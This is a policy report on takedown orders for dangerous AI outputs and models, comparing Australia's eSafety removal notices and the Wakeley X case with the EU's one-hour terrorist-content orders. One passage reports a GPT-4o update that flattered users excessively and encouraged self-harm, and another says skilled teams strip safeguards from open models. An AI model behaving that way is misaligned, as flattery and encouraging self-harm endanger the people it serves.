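# Takedown orders as a rapid response to dangerous AI outputs and models

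## What a takedown order does and what it could target in AI

A takedown order is a binding demand by a public authority that an online service remove something or block access to it. Governments created these orders for material that people post, such as terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. The deadlines have become very short. The European Union gives hosting services one hour to remove or block terrorist content. In 2026, India cut its deadline for illegal content from 36 hours to three, DW reported.

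Generative AI has added to the things that an authority might want offline. These now include fake nudes of real people, a chatbot's instructions for building a weapon, websites that digitally undress people in photographs, and the files needed to run AI models. In some cases, an authority could fairly clearly get the dangerous item offline within hours and this would help, but in others even a prompt order would change very little.

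### The parts of an order

A takedown order has eight parts: the legal trigger, which defines what material an authority may act against; the authority that issues the order; the addressee that must carry it out; the way the order identifies the item; a deadline; a territory; a penalty for disobedience; and a route of appeal. Australia's Online Safety Act and the European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content show how legislators specify these parts. eSafety's *Online Content Scheme* (2025) explains how the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's national online safety regulator, sends removal notices under the Australian act.

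| Part | Australia: removal notice | European Union: terrorist content |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Class 1 material: anything that the national classifiers have refused to classify or probably would, including child abuse material and detailed instruction in crime | Incitement, recruitment, threats, and instructions for weapons or hazardous substances for use in a terrorist offence |
| Issuing authority | The eSafety Commissioner | A body that each member state chooses: administrative, police or judicial |
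| Addressee | Social media, messaging services, websites and the companies that host them | Any hosting service that offers its services in the EU and makes material public |
| Identification | Enough detail for the service to find the item, as far as practicable | An exact web address, with more detail where necessary |
| Deadline | 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows | One hour from receipt |
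| Territory | Users in Australia | All member states |
| Penalty | Up to 500 penalty units (A$156,500 for an individual at the rate in eSafety's guidance), and up to five times that for a company | Each member state sets its own, with the harshest for persistent failure |
| Appeal | Internal review, or the Administrative Review Tribunal | The courts, plus a check within 72 hours by the authority in the host's home state |

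In practice, both systems identify material by its web address. The removal notice that eSafety sent the social network X in April 2024 listed 65 addresses, all for posts with the same eleven-second video, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). A copy posted the next day would not be on the list. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers all kinds of illegal content, follows the same pattern. *Decisions to act against illegal content*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives "one or more precise URLs" as the typical way to locate an item. This method works well for a post but poorly for a model that thousands of people have already saved under other names.

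The deadlines understate how long removal takes, because they run from when the service receives the order, after somebody has found the item and an official has assessed it. Except in an emergency, a European authority must also explain the procedure to a host at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. eSafety often begins with an informal request instead of a formal order because, in its experience, such requests often get material removed faster.

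Several other instruments resemble a takedown order. In notice and takedown, a private complaint triggers the removal, and no official need be involved. An injunction comes from a court. eSafety could send its notice to X on its own authority, but to get an injunction enforcing the notice, it had to show a judge that there was a real issue to be tried and that the balance of convenience favored it. A blocking order goes to the companies that connect people to the internet, and it leaves the file on its server. Product recall goes further than any of these, since it also aims to retrieve or disable what customers already have. A takedown order does not, so people who have already downloaded a file can keep using it.

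### Four possible targets

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. A comparatively short program uses these numbers to turn a request into text or an image. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let users reach the model over the internet. These models are called hosted. Other developers publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls a model open-weight if the public can download its weights, even when the developer keeps the training data and training code private.

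People who download a model's weights can change them. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, often cheaply and for one purpose, such as drawing a particular actress. An adapter does much the same thing with a smaller file. The most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which alter the model's behaviour when a user loads the two files together. The adapter is useless without the original model. Users share fine-tunes and adapters through model hosts, which are websites for uploading and downloading models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

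An authority could aim an order at a single generated item, a hosted model or tool, a fine-tune or adapter on a model host, or the weights of a general model.

A platform that carries an AI-generated fake image can delete it, just as it would delete a photograph, and can find further copies by hash matching, which compares short codes computed from the contents of files. As with a photograph, the platform can remove every copy it hosts, but no order reaches the copies on private disks. AI adds another difficulty because a generator can easily produce a new fake of the same person, or put the same instructions in other words, and the new file will not match the old code. The European regulation applies to material that a user has made available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A chatbot's answer to one user in a private session does not fit that description, so there is nothing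 to take down until the user posts it somewhere.

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off directly, and nobody needs to recognise copies as long as the weights have not leaked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a government can demand the same thing, as the United States did in June 2026 with two Anthropic models. The US demand drew complaints of improvised regulation, which appear in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

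A month later two members of the US Congress introduced a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would write such a power into law. According to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down each model. The Homeland Security Secretary could order the shutdown of any system the Secretary judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Australian and European orders are triggered by material that already exists, whereas an order under the bill would depend on what a system might do.

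Shutting down a hosted tool ends only one provider's service, though, and many hosted tools are simple interfaces to model weights that anyone can download. Hugging Face lets users run such tools, which it calls Spaces, on its cloud service. The nonprofit AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing Spaces a plain request to make a woman topless, and seven complied, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Hugging Face could delete all seven in minutes, but the underlying models would still be available to anyone who wanted to build another.

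An order against a fine-tune or adapter would naturally go to the model host, and a web address or hash is enough to identify an unaltered file. The difficulty is that there are so many files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, 80 per cent of them LoRA adapters, with almost 15 million downloads in total. That is an average of more than 400 downloads per model, so an order would usually arrive after copies had left the site. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024 alone, so an authority listing them one address at a time would have had to add more than 70 a day for a single website.

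The weights of a general model are the hardest target. The developer and model hosts can delete their download pages, but they can't delete copies on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. They point out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release as it could the GPT-4o update. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, reach the same conclusion. They write that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, because nobody can close an open model again.

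Recognising a copy is harder here too. Hash matching finds only exact duplicates, but users routinely alter weights for innocent reasons, such as rounding the numbers to shrink the file or merging two models. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, but according to Casper and colleagues, current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes like these. Statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. Testing a single pair takes little computation, but charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. An authority could therefore probably check a particular suspected model, but it could not search a whole site for descendants of a banned one.

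The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that deletion by the big hosts is still a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. A skilled team can also strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which casual users with no skill can then download.

### A single image and a tool that makes them

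A harmful image and a tool that produces such images are different problems, even when the same law forbids both. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) regard models as both content and tools. They point out that one image may distress the people who see it, while somebody could connect a generative model to automated systems that spread its output across the internet. AI Forensics set up a decoy Space that logged requests but produced no images. It received more than a thousand requests in one week without being advertised as an adult service. The Next Web reports that nearly three quarters were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those, or roughly 600, asked for the removal of clothes from a person in an uploaded photo. If the tool had worked, an authority targeting the images would have needed hundreds of separate removals, for pictures that mostly never appear in public.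 One order against the tool would have stopped them all until users found another tool.

An order against a model is harder to justify than an order against an image. An official can look at an image and decide whether it fits the legal trigger. A file of weights contains only numbers, so the case against a model has to rest on how people use it or are likely to use it, and most models that can produce something illegal are used almost entirely for other things. Deleting an image helps an existing victim, but people can still use the model to make more. Deleting the model spares future victims without removing any existing image.

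### Harm that grows and harm that needs one reader

How much an hour's delay matters depends on how the item causes harm. Some harm grows with each viewing. A picture of child abuse injures the child again whenever new people see it, and eSafety weighs the renewed trauma from distribution separately from the harm of making the material. A fake nude causes harm in a similar way. Every hour such a picture is offline helps, even if the order comes late or copies survive elsewhere, because fewer people see it.

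Other harm can come from a single capable reader. Ten thousand people may read working instructions for a chemical weapon and do nothing with them, but one person with the training, materials and motive could use them. Fast removal helps a great deal if that person has not yet found the instructions but does almost nothing afterwards, and the authority will seldom know whether that person already has.

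For any of the four targets, the value of an incomplete removal depends on whether the harm comes from many users or a few. An adapter for celebrity nudes does more harm the more people use it, so removing it from Civitai reduces the number of pictures even if people can still find copies. An open-weight model that could help a terrorist build a weapon is dangerous because of a handful of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that removal hinders casual users much more than determined ones. Removal is therefore more useful against fake nudes, where casual users probably do much of the damage, than against weapons, where all the danger comes from a determined few.

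### Five measures

Takedown cases can be compared by speed, reach, accuracy, persistence of copies and reversibility. Speed is the time until users can no longer get the item. It is best measured from both the item's first appearance and the order, since a service can meet a one-hour deadline for a video that has been online for a week. Reach is the range of services and countries in which the item disappears. A platform may delete a post worldwide or use geo-blocking, which hides it only from users whose internet address appears to be in a given country.

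Accuracy concerns mistakes, typically over-removal, which is the loss of lawful material through an error, a vague rule or fear of penalties. The European regulation directs governments to design penalties that do not encourage over-removal. The stakes are higher for more general targets, because an order against a general model removes all its lawful uses along with the dangerous one, while wrongly deleting an image removes only that image. Persistence of copies refers to what remains available elsewhere after the addressee has complied, on other websites, on private computers or in altered versions.

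Reversibility is how easily an authority can undo an order it should not have made. European hosts must keep removed content for six months and restore it immediately if the authority in their home state finds that the order broke the rules. A hosted model is also easy to restore because its provider still has the weights, though people who relied on the model have to do without it until then.

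## Australia's removal notice to X over the Wakeley stabbing video

Within about a day of an attacker stabbing a bishop in Sydney in April 2024, the Australian regulator eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts containing a video of the attack. X hid the posts from users with Australian internet addresses but left them up for everyone else. eSafety then asked a court to have the posts hidden worldwide, but lost. Most of the dispute after the order was about where in the world it applied.

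### What section 109 requires

eSafety sent the notice under section 109 of the Online Safety Act 2021, which the Federal Court of Australia set out in its judgment. Four conditions must hold. The material must be, or have been, on a social media service or another service that the section covers. The Commissioner must be satisfied that it is class 1 material. People in Australia must be able to access it. Finally, the service must not be one of the exempt services for parliamentary, court or official-inquiry content. Even then the Commissioner has a choice, because the section says that she "may" give a notice.

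eSafety based its removal notice for the Wakeley video on a prediction that the Classification Board, the national body that rates films, would refuse to classify it. This was faster than waiting for the Board to rule, because one official can make such a prediction at a desk. The official had to judge whether the video offended against generally accepted "standards of morality, decency and propriety" so badly that the Board would ban it.

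A notice obliges the service to take "all reasonable steps to ensure the removal of the material" within 24 hours. Under section 12, material counts as removed once none of the service's users in Australia can access or receive it there, so the service need not delete it. Section 111 imposes a civil penalty on a service that fails to comply with a notice when it is able to. eSafety's *Removal notice requiring you to remove class 1 material from your service* (2026), a release of notices from September 2025, puts the maximum penalty for a company at A$825,000, with a separate contravention for each further day of delay.

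### From the attack to the tribunal

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April | An attacker stabs Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during an evening sermon in Wakeley. eSafety receives four complaints about posts on X and emails the company. |
| 16 April | eSafety asks X informally to remove the posts, then issues the removal notice for 65 web addresses. |
| 22 April | Justice Kennett of the Federal Court grants an interim injunction. |
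| 24 April | He extends it to 10 May, to give X time to assemble evidence. |
| 10 May | After a hearing with both sides, he extends it over the weekend. |
| 13 May | He refuses any further extension, and publishes his reasons the next day. |
| By 6 June | eSafety drops the Federal Court case. |
| Before 14 October | The two sides agree to tribunal orders that end the dispute. |

X first replied that its teams were aware of the situation and that eSafety should use the company's legal requests form. eSafety submitted the form, received two ticket numbers and heard nothing more, so it sent the formal notice the same day. Other companies cooperated more quickly. eSafety named Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram as having complied with its requests and notices, and some services deleted the posts. eSafety also ordered search engines to stop linking to the video in Australia,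 according to eSafety's *Media statement* (2024).

X chose to geo-block the video. Justice Kennett's judgment doesn't give the date of the block, so it is unclear from the judgment whether X met the 24-hour deadline. eSafety objected to geo-blocking because Australians using virtual private networks (VPNs) could still watch the video on X. Many Australians use VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing the connection through another place.

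At the first hearing, X's lawyer appeared by video link without instructions, so the judge in effect heard only the regulator. His injunction ordered X to hide the posts from all its users within 24 hours, behind a warning that nobody could click past. X does not seem to have complied. On 10 May, 18 days later, the judge suppressed the list of the posts' addresses because publishing it would show people where to find the video on X if they got around the geo-block.

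### Why the judge refused a worldwide order

To keep the injunction, eSafety had to show a plausible case for a permanent one. X first challenged the notice itself, arguing that no reasonable person could class an eleven-second clip, in which the knife is not clearly visible, with material that Australia bans outright. Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia did not accept this. He thought it "certainly arguable" that the violence was too brief and undetailed for a ban, but the official was entitled to disagree, and a tribunal could weigh the merits.

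X had a better argument about the official's observation that the state premier and police had called the attack a terrorist act. The judge saw a strong argument that this label was irrelevant to how the Board would rate a film, but held that the official could consider it when deciding whether to use her power, because the label might make the video more useful to terrorist recruiters.

eSafety then won the argument about VPNs. Section 12 refers to "any of the end-users in Australia", and Justice Kennett gave the words their ordinary meaning: people physically in the country, whatever their internet address suggests. The act aims to protect "Australians" and applies to conduct overseas, and nothing in it defines a person's location by the route of their connection. On this reading X's geo-block had not fully removed the posts. Both sides accepted that only worldwide removal or hiding would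 keep the video from every VPN user in Australia.

eSafety lost, however, on the word "reasonable". Justice Kennett distinguished what a company may reasonably choose to do from what the law may reasonably require of it. X could easily have justified deleting the posts, since other platforms had done so and no US law prevented it. But a legal duty to take reasonable steps also depends on expense, technical difficulty, the time available and the interests of other people, who in this case were X's users in every other country.

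Their interests mattered because of the comity of nations, the respect that states owe to each other's jurisdiction. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate matters that properly belong to another state unless it uses clear words to do so. On eSafety's reading of the act, an Australian official could decide what social media users anywhere were allowed to see, including material with no link to Australia. The judge found no clear words giving eSafety that power. The act applies generally to conduct overseas, but that was not enough, because it did not settle which steps were reasonable.

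Justice Kennett also doubted that a worldwide order would work. The two sides' experts on US law agreed that no US court would enforce the injunction. Alice Dawkins of the advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia explains in the Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* that both experts saw a conflict with the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. They disagreed about section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The video was also still on other platforms, though harder to find there. An order affecting millions of uninvolved people would have needed good prospects of success and a good reason to expect results, and he saw little of either.

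The ruling was interlocutory, meaning that it settled only whether a temporary order should continue until the trial. The judge also did not have to decide whether X should have done more than geo-blocking but less than global removal, because all four versions of the final order that eSafety proposed would have applied worldwide.

### For and against global removal

eSafety argued that the act's definition required a service to keep material from everyone in Australia, so a geo-block that some Australians could get around was not enough. It wanted to stop the footage from going viral, inciting further violence and reaching children, who could easily find it on X. It also pointed out that X had told the European Commission it had "globally deleted" 40,000 items after reports of illegality, so X routinely deleted material worldwide when it agreed that the material should go.

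Dawkins adds that class 1 includes child sexual abuse material, which platforms should delete, not just hide from one country. A narrow reading of "reasonable steps" might weaken notices against that material too. This worry seems overstated, because Justice Kennett confined his comity argument to "the circumstances of the present case". A worldwide order against material that other countries also ban would intrude much less on their choices than one against the Wakeley video, which was lawful to show in the United States, where X makes its decisions.

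The case against global removal depends on the risk that other governments would misuse the power. Justice Kennett mentioned widespread alarm that governments of all kinds, "not all of which would be benign", might claim it. A country with strict laws against insulting its rulers could cite the Australian precedent, and people affected abroad would have no vote in that country and no practical way to appeal. In UTS's *Bishop video* (2024), media law scholar Derek Wilding recalled doubting the need for a worldwide ban even before the ruling, and criticised eSafety's "muddled explanation" of why the footage was serious enough to ban at all.

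eSafety replied that its notice left commentary and public debate alone and "only concerns the video", in a statement quoted in Capital Brief's *eSafety Commissioner says removal notice applied only to video of violent stabbing*. That limits the damage to free expression without eliminating it, since footage can itself be evidence in a debate about an attack.

No court or tribunal settled these questions. eSafety dropped the Federal Court case, citing the amount of litigation it had under way, and said it welcomed an independent review in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal would have decided whether the video was class 1 material, but the parties first agreed on orders that resolved the matter. eSafety said that it preferred to wait for the government's review of the act, and that too much time had passed for the footage to have any news value.

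### The videos of 2025 and 2026

eSafety handled its next big cases differently. In September 2025 Australians complained about footage of three killings in the United States: those of the political activist Charlie Kirk, the Ukrainian refugee Iryna Zarutska and the motel manager Chandra Mouli Nagamallaiah. This time eSafety did not rely on prediction alone. It obtained rulings from the Classification Board, which refused to classify the footage, and gave platforms a chance to remove it voluntarily before sending notices to X and Meta. It also told both companies that geo-blocking would be enough. On the question it had fought over in 2024, the regulator had in practice given way.

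A 24-hour order can take days from end to end. eSafety learned of Kirk footage on X on 11 September, the day the Board banned it. It sent the notice on 13 September, which gave X until the 14th. The notice to Meta, dated 12 September, listed seven posts on Facebook and Instagram individually. The first contained a video the Board had banned. For each of the other six, the official had to state separately that the content was substantially similar to a banned video. eSafety later complained that the major platforms had been slow and inconsistent in applying their own rules to the footage.

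X applied to the Classification Review Board, which hears appeals from the Classification Board. In December 2025, the Review Board lowered the classification of two Kirk videos and one of the Zarutska killing to R18+, the adults-only rating, so they were no longer class 1 material. The *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28”)* (2025) gives the reasons for the Zarutska decision. The majority relied on the blurred knife, the security camera's distance, the lack of editing and the public debate the footage had prompted. A minority would have kept the ban.

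This was a serious failure of accuracy. A service must obey a notice while a review is pending, and the Zarutska review finished 80 days after the original ban. If X and Meta obeyed, Australian adults lost access to lawful footage of major news events in the weeks when people were most likely to be discussing them. The Free Speech Union of Australia had also challenged the Zarutska notice to X, which it dated to 26 September. *Australia’s order for X to remove killing video is unlawful* (Panichi and Sinha, 2025) reports the union's argument that the notice breached the constitution's implied freedom of political communication.

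X lost the next review in May 2026, when the Classification Review Board upheld a ban on a 73-second video of the aftermath of the mass shooting at Bondi on 14 December 2025. The video lingered on identifiable victims, some of them apparently dead. The Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026) records that its members were split again. X argued that the footage was objective and unaltered, and a similar quality had counted in its favour in the December decision. This time the majority held that the absence of editing made the footage more raw and intrusive. The two videos were very different, and both decisions may well be right. But an official with a day to predict the outcome would have had trouble telling whether the lack of editing would count for or against a ban.

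### How often eSafety uses the power

Formal notices are rare. eSafety (2026) compiled the figures below in response to a freedom of information request. They cover illegal and restricted content. Australian financial years begin in July.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints | 6,774 | 11,056 | 13,209 | 19,704 | 14,600 | 65,343 |
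| Section 109 notices | 6 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 38 |
| Notices to hosting companies (section 110) | 6 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 | 36 |
| Link deletion notices to search engines | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Informal requests and notifications | 0 | 535 | 1,449 | 1,217 | 389 | 3,590 |

eSafety issued half of all section 109 notices in the last six months of 2025. Even so, it made about 48 informal approaches for every formal removal notice. It counted the notices it sent but not the hours services took to comply, so its figures cannot show whether the 24-hour deadline works.

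The informal route has since become legally riskier. According to the opposition senator Sarah Henderson, a user named Baumgarten challenged the removal of a post from X after eSafety contacted the company. eSafety argued that it had only told X informally that the post broke X's terms of service. The Administrative Review Tribunal rejected this argument and found that eSafety had exceeded its powers, and the Full Federal Court dismissed eSafety's appeal. X restored the post.

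### What Parliament changed

Dawkins had urged Parliament to spell out what "reasonable steps" means. Parliament amended the act on 25 November 2026, but the published drafting took a different approach. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes a general duty on services to keep users safe, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. The duty takes effect in a year and replaces the existing industry codes, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that higher penalties for ignoring removal notices already apply.

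The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), detailed the changes to takedown notices but kept the wording that led to eSafety's defeat in 2024. It addressed altered copies only of material that bullies a child or abuses an adult. Normally, a person must complain to the service before eSafety can order such material removed. Under the draft, eSafety could act without that complaint if someone reposted the material within six months of an earlier notice, even if they had cropped or shortened it, taken screenshots or changed the text. The regulator would still have to find the new copy and send another notice.

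A general duty may do more to address copies of a video than any removal notice can. In July 2026 eSafety sued Telegram under an existing industry standard, alleging that it had failed to detect known terrorist videos. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026) lists the seven-year-old livestream of the Christchurch mosque shooting among those videos.

### Using a section 109 notice against AI material

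Some AI output would easily meet the legal test, since class 1 material includes detailed instruction in crime. If someone posted a chatbot's bomb-making instructions on X, eSafety could order X to remove them, as it did with the Wakeley video.

A removal notice would still have to name each post. For an ordinary video, an official can compare a new copy with one that the Board has banned, as happened with six of Meta's seven posts. When a language model rewords a set of instructions, the new version may leave out a crucial step or add one, so somebody has to judge it afresh. Even small changes can alter what the law permits. The Review Board warned in its Zarutska decision that an unblurred version of the same footage might deserve a ban. The draft's rule on reposts would help little, even if Parliament extended it to class 1, because it covers altered copies of old material. A fake nude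 that a generator makes from scratch is arguably new material, even if it shows the same victim.

Geo-blocking works less well for model weights than for a video. Blocking the stabbing video on X kept most Australians from seeing it, since few people would turn on a VPN to find it, and a person in Brazil who watched it did no harm to anyone in Australia. With weights, one Australian with a VPN can download the file and pass it to others, who can run it without visiting the blocked site. People abroad can still download it openly, and if the model helps one of them make a weapon or attack computer networks, Australians may be among those harmed.

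Only worldwide deletion would reduce that risk, and Justice Kennett's reasoning suggests that section 109 could not force an unwilling American host to do it. A judge might weigh the interests differently if the file threatened many lives, but the order would still be hard to enforce in the United States. In the Wakeley case, posts came down worldwide only when companies chose to delete them.

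## Europe's one-hour orders for terrorist content and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's deadline is one hour, compared with Australia's 24, but it applies only to terrorist content. Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, defines terrorist content to include some instructions for making weapons. For other illegal material, European authorities and users rely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets no fixed number of hours.

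### How a one-hour order works

Each member state chooses the authority that issues its orders. Spain chose its intelligence centre for terrorism and organised crime, Germany its federal criminal police, France a police office for cybercrime and Romania its telecoms regulator, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). None of these is a court, and the regulation does not require them to get a judge's approval. In January 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 of the 27 member states for failing to name an authority and for related lapses. By the end of that year, 23 states had named one.

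To issue an order, an official fills in a standard form with the type of terrorist content, the reasons for the order, and the exact web address, then signs and time-stamps it electronically. The service must remove the material or block access to it as soon as possible, and at most an hour after the form arrives, then report when it did so. If the form contains obvious errors or too little information to find the item, the hour starts only once the authority fixes the problem. A service that cannot comply for technical reasons outside its control also gets more time.

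In an emergency, an authority can issue a first order without giving 12 hours' notice, for instance when a life is in imminent danger or the material shows an ongoing attack.

Orders often cross borders. If the German police send one to a platform based in Ireland, they must copy it to the Irish authority at the same time. That authority has 72 hours to check, on its own initiative, whether the order seriously or manifestly breaks the regulation or violates fundamental rights. The platform, or the user who posted the material, also has 48 hours to request a check, and the authority then has 72 hours to decide. If it finds a breach, the order lapses and the platform must restore the material, unless its own terms forbid it. The checks don't delay removal, because the platform must comply first.

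An order applies in all member states but not outside them. In October 2023, services complied with German orders against Hamas propaganda by blocking it within the EU. People elsewhere could still see it, as could Europeans using a VPN. eSafety tried to close the same gap in the Wakeley case, but European authorities have less to argue about in court because their law specifies where an order applies.

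Services that systematically or persistently miss the deadline face fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Both the service and the user can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it. But the user may not learn of the order in time, because an authority can forbid the service to disclose it for six weeks, and for another six if public security requires it.

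### Would dangerous AI output count as terrorist content?

The regulation lists five types of terrorist content. The most relevant to AI is instruction on making or using "explosives, firearms or other weapons". The same clause covers noxious or hazardous substances, and the preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The preamble describes all such instruction as being for the purpose of committing or contributing to a terrorist offence.

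A chatbot's answer could meet this definition once somebody posts it publicly, because the regulation covers text regardless of who or what wrote it. Purpose is harder to judge. If a user pasted a chatbot's recipe for an explosive into an open Telegram channel beneath a call for attacks, an authority could order Telegram to remove it. If a safety researcher posted the same recipe to show that the chatbot's safeguards had failed, the exemption for research would probably apply, even though a bomber could use the recipe just as well. Many posts would have no such context, so the authority would have to infer the purpose from the wording and the potential for harm. The regulation doesn't cover a recipe for poisoning a spouse, whereas Australia's class 1 covers detailed instruction in any crime.

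A chatbot's private answer falls outside the regulation because it is not public. Another obstacle is that the regulation defines a hosting service as one that stores information supplied by a user, and the answer comes from the company's own model. If the user published the conversation through a public link, the company would be storing and displaying it at the user's request, so an order against the shared page would probably be valid. A chat group that requires registration counts as public if it admits everyone automatically, but not if a person decides whom to let in.

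A website that lets users share model files with the public is probably a hosting service, since the regulation covers file-sharing. But model weights fit the definition of terrorist content poorly, because they produce no instructions until somebody loads and prompts them, and a general model has many lawful uses. An authority would have its best case against a fine-tune that a terrorist group had trained on bomb manuals and advertised for use in attacks. It could argue that the file resembles a compressed manual, which is also unreadable without software. Its case would be stronger if the group were on the EU's terrorist list, because the preamble treats authorship by a listed group as an important factor.

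No judge has yet ruled on such questions. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that nobody had yet used the right to challenge an order in court. For a general model, the more natural legal route is the EU's AI Act, which has its own powers of withdrawal and recall.

The regulation also excludes several kinds of companies that an authority might want to reach: domain registrars, payment firms, companies that protect websites against attack, and cloud providers that only rent computers to a website's operator. An authority could therefore order a forum to delete a recipe, but if the forum refused, the authority could not use this regulation to make the forum's cloud provider cut off service.

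### From 349 orders to more than 3,400

Authorities issued few orders at first. The European Commission knew of at least 349 by the end of 2023, from six countries: 249 from Germany, 62 from Spain, 26 from France, eight from Austria and two each from Czechia and Romania. Germany sent all of its orders, most of them to Telegram, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

Platforms complied quickly with the early orders. In April 2023 Spain ordered Telegram to remove a document glorifying right-wing attacks and the Internet Archive to remove an Islamic State combat video, and both complied in less than an hour. In July the text-sharing site Justpaste.it removed al-Qaeda propaganda just as quickly after an order from France. Of the 349 orders, the Commission counted ten that were not carried out by the deadline, all sent to the same service. That would put compliance at about 97 per cent,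 although only 18 governments had supplied information.

The Commission completed a fuller evaluation, due by June 2024, in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 85 a month for the whole EU. As of April 2025, the content had come down in 92 per cent of cases.

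The 92 per cent figure counts removals at any time after an order, so it doesn't measure compliance with the one-hour deadline. About one order in 12 had not led to removal. The figure is oddly lower than the 97 per cent for 2023, even though removal at any time is an easier test than removal within the hour. Authorities may have started sending orders to less cooperative services, or the two figures may count different things.

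Governments reported trouble getting orders to some services based outside the EU that had not appointed a legal representative inside it, as required. Meta also caused problems by accepting orders only through a web form. Spain complained that it could not use the form to give Meta the required 12 hours' notice, or to copy the order to the authority in Meta's home state when submitting it.

FRISCO, a project funded by the Commission, surveyed or interviewed 48 European hosting services and found that the smallest knew little about the regulation and often had nobody on duty at night. More than half did not moderate what users posted, and said they had never come across terrorist content. The Commission reports that malicious users are increasingly turning to smaller services, possibly because the large ones moderate better. If dangerous AI files also moved to smaller services, an authority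 might issue a valid one-hour order when nobody was on duty to receive it.

### Voluntary referrals

European authorities make far more voluntary requests than orders. In these requests, called referrals, an authority or Europol, the EU's police agency, points out material to a service, which then decides whether the material breaks its own terms. Europol's PERCI platform, which transmits both referrals and orders, handled almost 190,000 referrals in the period covered by the November evaluation, about 56 for each order. The ratio is similar in Australia, where eSafety makes about 48 informal approaches for each formal removal notice.

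FRA reports that authorities often find referrals quicker and more flexible than orders. In October 2023 the German police first sent referrals about the Hamas material, and issued orders only when services did not act on them. Spain went straight to an order in its first two cases because they were urgent and clearly met the legal definition.

Referrals also avoid most of the regulation's safeguards. No authority in another country reviews them, and governments need not include them in their annual reports. The European Commission noted in 2024 that services had become more responsive to referrals since the regulation took effect, and presented this as a benefit. But the people FRA interviewed suggested that some services may delete whatever a referral mentions, without properly assessing it, because they expect an order to follow. Both accounts could be true, since the threat of an order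 can make cooperation both faster and less voluntary.

### Over-removal and uneven treatment

The Commission asked FRA to study the regulation's effects on fundamental rights. FRA interviewed 62 experts, including officials from the issuing authorities, staff of hosting services, academics and members of civil-society groups, and gathered basic legal information on all 27 EU countries. FRA acknowledges that the interviews are not representative of the EU as a whole. The study did not check a sample of removed posts for mistakes, so it can show how over-removal might happen but not how often it does.

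Much of the concern was about the definition of terrorist content, which includes material that incites terrorism by glorifying it. Interviewees found it hard to separate glorification from radical but lawful opinion. Officials said they tried to act only against clear cases. A service that thinks an order is mistaken must still remove the material before it can object, and it risks a penalty if it refuses. Smaller services are particularly likely to defer to the authority. FRA recommends letting a service challenge an order before complying if it has well-founded doubts that the material is terrorist content.

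Such a change would protect lawful speech but slow removal in the disputed cases. FRA's interviewees broadly agreed that some material needs very fast removal, but some doubted that everything within the definition is equally urgent. A sensible compromise might keep the one-hour rule for emergencies, which the regulation already defines, and allow more time for the rest.

FRA also found that authorities and services concentrate on jihadist material. This focus, the vague definition and the difficulty of judging posts in some languages put Muslims and Arabic speakers at greater risk of losing lawful posts. Services increasingly rely on automated tools, and their human reviewers may lack the time or language skills to correct mistakes. Some people in the affected communities may stop posting for fear of attracting the attention of counterterrorism police. Right-wing terrorist material gets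 comparatively little attention, so unlawful posts of that kind could stay online.

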